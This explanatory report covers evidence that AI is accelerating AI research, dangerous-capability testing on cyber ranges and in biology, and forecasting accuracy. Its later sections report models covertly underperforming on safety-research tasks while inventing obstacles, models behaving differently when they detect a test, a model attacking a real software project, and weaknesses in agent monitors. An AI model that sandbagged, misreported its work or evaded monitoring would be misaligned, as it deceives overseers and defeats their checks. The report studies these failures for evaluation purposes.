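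Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since a list of the methods that sped up Anthropic's research would be valuable to a competitor. But it also means that companies will tend to be least willing to publish the most useful evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Full publication would not necessarily settle what the evidence shows, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

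### Other explanations for the faster rise

Some critics accept that Anthropic's scores rose faster but doubt that AI research assistance is the reason. The scores may have jumped just once, in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more capable family of models. For a while, a single jump can look the same as a lasting increase in speed.

Suppose an index rose by 15 points a year until October 2025. If its speed then doubled, it would gain 15 points by April 2026. It would gain the same amount if its speed stayed the same but a new model added 7.5 points in April. The gains since October 2025 would differ only after April, reaching 30 points by October 2026 under the first explanation and 22.5 under the second.

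METR's data on unreleased models are valuable because they extend the record beyond Mythos. METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that models the company never released could appear on the same timeline as the others. Mowshowitz thinks a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in speed, could explain the public models but not the unreleased ones. Including the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

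The unreleased models don't rule out a jump combined with a faster rate of progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted quite well. dprkay suspects that progress for much of 2026 was about 1.5 times as fast as before and has reached twice the old speed only recently. Two of the unreleased models also share dates with public ones, which dprkay takes to mean that the unreleased and public versions came from the same pretrained models. If so, METR has fewer independent data points than appear on its chart.

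Another objection is that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which had the same effect at OpenAI a year or so earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the best scores on the public Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025, so each company sped up once, and the industry as a whole did not speed up twice. Nobody attributed OpenAI's change to coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause.

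The unreleased models do little to answer this objection. Their scores kept rising quickly after Mythos, which is evidence against a single jump, but OpenAI's scores also kept rising quickly after 2024. We would expect a lasting change of speed from either reinforcement learning or AI assistance. METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it gives factors other than AI a large role in late 2025. They disagree about why Anthropic was still improving so quickly a year later, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are mostly redacted.

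Other evidence could help show whether reinforcement learning or AI assistance explains the faster progress. OpenAI adopted large-scale reinforcement learning early, so if AI assistance is now speeding up research generally, OpenAI's index scores should show a second acceleration. Its pretraining loss did fall faster in 2026, but OpenAI may have been recovering from a stall. Anthropic could also publish how much compute it spent on reinforcement learning for each model. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already takes up so much of training compute that its share may be unable to double again. If reinforcement learning was the main cause, progress should slow once that share stops growing, whereas AI assistance should keep progress fast or make it faster.

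An experiment would be more convincing than either. A company could randomly choose some research teams to receive each new model two months later than the others, then compare how many improvements each group finds. The delay would slow the company's progress somewhat, and teams would benefit from each other's methods, which would make the models' effect look smaller than it is.

### How much faster researchers work

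Researchers have also tried to measure AI's help with research more directly, and have obtained very different numbers.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Informal staff polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | 12 times faster at their own work |
| Staff estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos | About 4 times as productive |
| METR survey of AI users | 3 times the speed, 1.4 to 2 times the value |
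| Code that Anthropic's engineers ship | 8 times as much as in 2021–2025 |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, August 2026 | AI leads 26% of the work |
| METR's expenditure horizon | $0 to $3,000 |

The polls at Anthropic are the weakest of this evidence, because staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat channel. Even careful estimates by staff are hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines a fourfold speed-up. The company would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour, including thinking and meetings. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models helped that much.

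In the survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. They reported larger gains in speed than in value, as one would expect if they used AI partly for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these figures, and people have misjudged such effects before. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down.

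Counting code doesn't rely on people's impressions, but it measures only one part of research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that under every standard economic model he tried, an eightfold rise in merged code implies that researchers are more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. The result assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before AI wrote most of it. Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of useful code. Eight times as much useful code would then give about 2.8 times the output. But if AI writes two lines where a person would have written one, useful code would rise only fourfold and output would only double.

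Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures AI's role across all kinds of research work. IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, chat messages and other documents from July 2026 and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI does most of the task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

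By August 2026 AI led about 26% of the work, compared with less than 1% in February. No category had reached AL5. The rise is too large for small rating errors to explain, but a model that rates its own family's work may be consistently biased, and people would need to rate a sample to find out. The index also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If AI led 26% of the work by time and finished it instantly, people would still have to do the other 74%, and research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

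The expenditure horizon, the budget beyond which a human expert achieves more than an AI agent, is harder to inflate because it depends on the finished result. But it covers only agents working alone on one small contest, where a training run takes less than two minutes. METR notes that testing a pretraining method on a frontier model may cost millions of dollars in compute. There would also be no horizon to report if agents stopped running out of ideas sooner than people, because people would no longer overtake them at higher budgets. METR thinks that if this happened across frontier AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

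Some of these numbers may be less contradictory than they look. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that to double a company's overall rate of progress, its researchers must speed up by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in compute, researchers would have to produce three units a year from better methods instead of one.

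If labour and compute matter equally in research, much as in Greenblatt's formula, and the supply of compute grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of progress requires about 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, rising to about ten because the easiest improvements get used up first. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up in the staff polls. But if labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate would take less than five times as much labour. Because the calculation is so sensitive to its assumptions and the staff answered by emoji, the agreement between the two is weak support for either.

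### Safety rules based on the speed of progress

These estimates matter in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that Anthropic meets it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might meet the threshold very soon, and Cotra thinks it already has.

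METR reached a more cautious conclusion about an earlier date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A company can therefore cross this kind of threshold before its models are especially dangerous, as an early warning is meant to allow.

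The rule is hard to apply because the baseline is uncertain. If progress now runs at 30 points a year, the company has reached the threshold if its fastest earlier rate was 15 (a ratio of 2.0), but not if it was 18 (a ratio of 1.7). METR warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls for a common minimum standard that outsiders can check. It argues that nobody can compare companies' current thresholds, because companies set their own in different terms and often rely on private tests. A company with weaker rules can then put pressure on others to relax theirs.

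For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they would define a threshold by expected harm, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological weapons. AI that automates AI research has no single route to harm, so they propose tracking the rate of progress instead. An auditor would choose a measure of AI progress, establish its past trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend.

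An index such as the ECI could measure the speed of progress. Suppose the rule required extra safeguards when progress reached twice its normal speed, and normal speed was 15 points a year. A model released six months after the last one would be on trend if it scored 7.5 points higher, and would trigger the safeguards if it scored 15 points higher. A single model may be unusually good, so an auditor would probably need to see several before being confident.

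A rule that triggers safeguards automatically would have to settle many details in advance. In METR's results, the same rise in Anthropic's scores counts as 1.9 times the old speed or 1.4 times, depending on whether the analysis includes other companies' models. An automatic trigger would also produce false alarms, since the method that Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data reported an acceleration 38% of the time when there was none. A company that wanted to avoid the safeguards could put less effort into the benchmarks in the index or delay calculating scores for its newest models. An auditor would therefore need access to unreleased models and the authority to test them.

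### Who may look inside

Companies have begun to give outsiders some of this access. In September, Anthropic described a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

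OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research had already spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this.

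Outside reviewers can contradict a company in public. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the claim that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. But a company can reduce access that it grants voluntarily. Midway through the autumn study, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives any evaluator in its position a reason to be lenient.

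Even detailed company figures can be hard to interpret without independent checks. Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026, according to IT之家. The rate may be low because the agents behaved well or because the monitor missed most of their bad behaviour. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. To estimate what the monitors miss, an outsider would need to read a random sample of the transcripts that neither system flagged.

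California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It also protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These duties help governments learn about accidents, but a company would not have to file an incident report because its research had doubled in speed. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that lawmakers should ask for METR's full report and whatever else the company knows.

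## Tests for dangerous capabilities

Company records can show that AI research is speeding up, but not whether a model could break into a well-defended network or help a novice make a biological weapon. Finding that out requires a separate test for each harm.

### From a threat to a threshold

Testers start by describing a threat, including who the attacker is and what skills and money they already have. They then break the attack into stages and work out which stages would stop that attacker today. Anterola and colleagues write the chance that the whole attack succeeds as a product:

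P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each stage after the earlier ones. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance at each of three stages but only a 5% chance at the fourth. The attack would then succeed 3.6% of the time. A model that made the three easy stages certain would raise the overall chance to only 5%, while a model that raised the fourth stage to 50% would raise the overall chance to 36%. Testers who measured only the easy stages would miss the more dangerous model.

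Attackers can also try more than one route through a stage. If two independent routes each work 30% of the time, someone who tries both gets through 51% of the time, so a test that covers only one will understate the danger.

Companies set thresholds, which are the levels of capability at which they promise to add safeguards or hold back a release. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds that three companies had published by July 2026.

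| Company | Threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | None, since its February 2026 policy dropped the category |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |

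OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm would follow, and therefore also on who can use the model. A model available only to a few vetted security firms could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

Harm matters most, but it is hard to calculate from a test score. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased this harm by 1% would add between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. Even if the 1% were known exactly, nobody could say whether the model had crossed a $5 billion threshold.

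### What repeated failure can rule out

A model passes a safety test of this kind by failing to do the dangerous task. This is weak evidence of safety, partly because testers usually make only a few attempts. If the model's true chance of success is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that testers can't exclude with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

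p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failures | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

After ten failures, the model might still succeed one time in four, which would be plenty for a criminal who can attack many targets.

More attempts only reduce the risk that a model fails every time through bad luck. If the instructions are poor or the time limit is too short, all 300 attempts will have the same problem, and the 1% limit will apply only to models used under those conditions. A model's attempts at the same task also tend to have similar results, as METR's time horizon data showed, so testers usually learn more from several different tasks than from repeating one.

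Few tests can both rule out a threat and show that one is real, because the two purposes call for different levels of difficulty. To rule out a threat, testers want a task somewhat easier than the real attack, since a model that fails it even with good support will probably fail the attack too. Showing that a threat is real takes a task at least as hard as the attack.

### Cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the best public series of tests for dangerous capabilities. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over without human help.

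In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges. The range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

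AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least some small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them. The test range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how it would do against a well-defended target. Mythos Preview failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that range, so the failure is only weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

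AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which overcame that second failure. It completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability can therefore become outdated without the release of a new model.

With so few attempts, comparisons between models are also uncertain. GPT-5.4 failed all ten of its attempts at The Last Ones, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten. If the two were equally capable, all three successes would go to GPT-5.5 by chance about one time in ten. GPT-5.5 also solved 71% of AISI's expert-level tasks on single skills, compared with 52% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

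AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from a security company. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted weaknesses in The Last Ones for models to find, but Zero Energy had stronger defences and no deliberate way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says Zero Energy is meant to test whether a model can find and use a route that nobody planted.

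AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. The table's run counts come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and its times and costs come from Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
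| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. By the same calculation used for repeated failure, its true success rate under these conditions is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI gave the models a goal but no advice on how to reach it. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

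Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack on a well-run company:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- One standard security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onward.
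- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

Other differences are harder to judge. Zero Energy was small and had no real users and no cloud services, whereas most organisations depend on the cloud. It also had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that accumulate in real companies and often make them easier to attack. AISI thinks better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

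In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI calls the change since April a rapid advance and says the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. The results fit the part of the threshold's definition about attacking well-defended targets from a general goal, if an unmonitored network counts as well defended. Britain's NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

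### What other indicators showed beforehand

Before the test, a forecaster could have seen from general indicators that cyber skills were improving fast, but not that the best models would go from never solving such a network to always solving it.

The most relevant trend was in AISI's 80% time horizons on cyber tasks. AISI estimated in November 2025 that these horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that they were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Someone who extended the two trends from April to November would have expected models to handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. To forecast results on Zero Energy, they would also have needed to know how long Zero Energy would take a person and how much its defences would hinder an AI. AISI warned that the trend could not show when AI would reach a particular threshold or how well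 it would do against defended systems.

AISI had also run out of tasks difficult enough to measure the trend. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. General benchmarks had the same problem. GPT-6 Astra had saturated the hardest part of FrontierMath, and OpenAI reported at the model's launch that it also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of general reasoning, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark.

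Tests of separate cyber skills showed a more modest change. Irregular, a security company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the average score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The average rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and hardly changed on avoiding detection. Gains of this size can still decide whether a long attack works, because every step has to succeed. To predict this, however, a forecaster would have had to know how many steps the attack required and which skill limited the older model.

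Specialists who tested GPT-6 Astra directly also reached different conclusions. Irregular found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while OpenAI said before the release that it could not rule out the Critical level. AISI's later result supports OpenAI's caution, although Irregular's targets may have been harder. Time limits may also matter, because more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took at least 42.6 hours, and a tester who stopped after a day would have missed them.

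The result surprised even AISI, whose chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Such a range takes five months to build, and on the 4.7-month trend the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles in that time. A range designed to be just out of reach may therefore be within reach by the time it is ready. GPT-6 Astra had also been on the market for more than two months when AISI published, so the range confirmed a dangerous capability in a model that people were already using. The earlier warning came from OpenAI's own tests.

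### Biology

A program can run a cyber test from start to finish, but much of the difficulty of making a biological weapon lies in physical laboratory work. Models do very well on written biology tests, but it is unclear how much they could help a beginner do that work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on this question. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that resemble parts of the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the best AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone, without instructions for the tasks, for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

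Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, and more of them reached almost every intermediate step. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube helped them most.

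This trial was too small to show that AI gives novices little help, though people often cite it as evidence of that. So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing them. Detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% probability would take roughly 500 people. The researchers and outside experts had expected far more successes, with the outside experts predicting that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it.

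The researchers also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial was easier than an actual attempt because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain the materials, and some tasks were simpler than real work. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. A more skilled user might have got much more help.

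Biology tests also go out of date before anyone can repeat them. The trial took more than 20,000 hours of participants' time, and developers had released stronger models by the time its results were published, six months after it ended. By comparison, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days, before the model was released.

Companies have to judge dangerous capabilities from indirect evidence. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and a higher one for novel weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give advance warning of a sudden large jump in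 capabilities.

The cyber results make this doubt more plausible. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so testers had no successes to extrapolate from, and a later model then solved it every time. Testers could at least build a realistic target for cyberattacks, but nobody can safely build a novel weapon to check whether a model's design works, so a sudden improvement in weapon design could go unnoticed for longer. However, the physical work may slow an attacker down even if the model's advice improves suddenly.

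### How a test can understate a model

Weak elicitation is the most common problem. In its work on cyber trends, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time, and says the limit understates what they can do. On its cyber ranges, it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

The software built around a model, called scaffolding, can matter as much as the model itself. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Cheap scaffolding then closed the gap, according to Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. Anyone relying on the original ranking would have thought only one of the models was dangerous. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation greatly understates the risk.

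Models may also detect that they are being tested, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. Detecting a test may change what a model does without making it less capable. In October 2026, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* described replaying a scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. The lower rate might mean that they are safer, or that they behave better when they identify a situation as a test.

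A model may also do worse on purpose, which is more troubling. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives the clearest evidence so far. After staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the other, without saying that it was holding back. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

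The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about some of the work, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the behaviour.

The experiment didn't use tests for dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't show that models fail such tests on purpose. But a test that asks for help with a weapon could easily raise the same doubts. If a model gave a poor answer for ethical reasons without saying so, the testers might conclude that it lacked the knowledge. Someone who later trained the reluctance away, or described the work as vaccine research, could use an ability the tests had appeared to rule out. An open refusal would be much less misleading, because the testers would know they had not measured the ability.

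Testers can try to detect strategic underperformance by comparing matched tasks, as OpenAI did, or by reading the steps a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, after which METR judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether anything could have made the results misleading. In separate experiments, METR found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a hidden clue, that reasoning almost always gave a monitor enough information to notice that it had used the clue. This supports reading a model's reasoning to detect complicated schemes, but a model may be able to do slightly worse without writing much about it. OpenAI's experience in 2026 also shows that monitors can miss a large drop in performance.

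### Safety margins and repeated tests

One response to all these problems is to act before a model reaches the dangerous level. As OpenAI's statement about Astra suggests, a company can add safeguards as soon as it can't rule out a capability, without waiting for proof.

The margin should depend on how often a company tests its models. Suppose the dangerous level is completing eight-hour cyber tasks reliably, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. That length would grow 2.4-fold in six months, so a company that tests every six months should act when a model can complete tasks of about 3.3 hours. A company that tests every three months can wait until about 5.1 hours. If progress is twice as fast, the company that tests every six months should act at about 1.4 hours. The margin also has to cover errors in elicitation.

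A wide margin has a drawback, because safeguards also block legitimate work by security researchers and biologists. It also gives little protection against a jump much larger than the trend. Partial progress may give a better warning than the number of complete successes. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones but completed half of the steps on average, so a rule based on steps could have triggered an alarm before any model finished.

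Regular testing should include unreleased models. OpenAI says it required GPT-6 Astra to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it, and that it monitors everything the model does, including its written reasoning. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR also considered whether models in the near future might pose a catastrophic risk, so that its conclusion would still hold after the next release. Using computing power more efficiently can also help. A tool from AISI stops running a test once the estimate is precise enough, which leaves more attempts for tests whose results are still uncertain.

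A test of a closed model can also warn about open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in AISI's tests, and AISI has since found smaller gaps. If a similar delay applied to Zero Energy, companies would have well under a year to improve their defences before attackers could use an open model without safeguards. But AISI cautions that the past delay doesn't show whether open models will repeat the recent jumps.

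## Forecasts compared with what happened

Anyone who can track AI progress should be able to predict it a year or two ahead better than someone guessing. Checking this requires forecasts that state a question, a date and a number or probability. Most public statements about the future of AI leave out at least one of these.

A common way to score a probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

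Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and a forecast of 2% scores 0.96 if the event happens.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either experts in the subjects or "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved on four tests.

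| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, but they were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50.

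Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. These results only weakly support extrapolating AI trends, because some of the rules' success came from questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities.

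An earlier experiment, run by AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, also found that forecasters underestimated progress on MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus did best, and superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

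### The current expert panel

In 2025 the institute began regular surveys of a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The outcomes of some of their forecasts are already known. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored the forecasts he made as a panel member alongside other people's. The table includes two of his forecasts, both more optimistic than most.

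| Made | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | When will AI solve a major open problem in mathematics? (over 1,000 AI researchers, median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| August–September 2025 | Will AI solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030? (panel experts) | 20% | Yes, in September 2026 |
| From August 2025 | Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
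| From August 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| April–May 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 (panel experts, median) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The Millennium Prize Problems are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve one. Their median forecast was 60% by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and 20% by 2030, according to Bazir. AI solved one of the problems about a year after the survey. An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so this miss alone is not strong evidence that the experts forecast badly. But if they had spread their 20% evenly over the years to 2030, they would have given that first year only about 4% or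 5%.

Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and work that needs new ideas.

The panel's time horizon forecast is a more direct test of whether forecasters use indicators well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the longest 80% horizon at the start of the survey as 1.5 hours. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original long-run rate. But METR had reported in January that its 50% horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the 80% horizon would have reached 5.8 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of six hours.

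The experts' longer-term forecast is harder to reconcile with the trend. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, which implies that the horizon would double only every 18 to 23 months from the start of the survey. The superforecasters' median was 2028, so they no longer expected slower progress than the experts.

Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misread low benchmark scores. On the S-shaped curve used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of one, a rise from 2% to 4% represents a gain in ability of 0.71 units. That is nearly as much as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.81 units) and more than three times as much as a rise from 10% to 12% (0.20 units). A model that has just doubled a tiny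 score may therefore be about to gain many points.

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world were more accurate. Most panel members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters still underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July.

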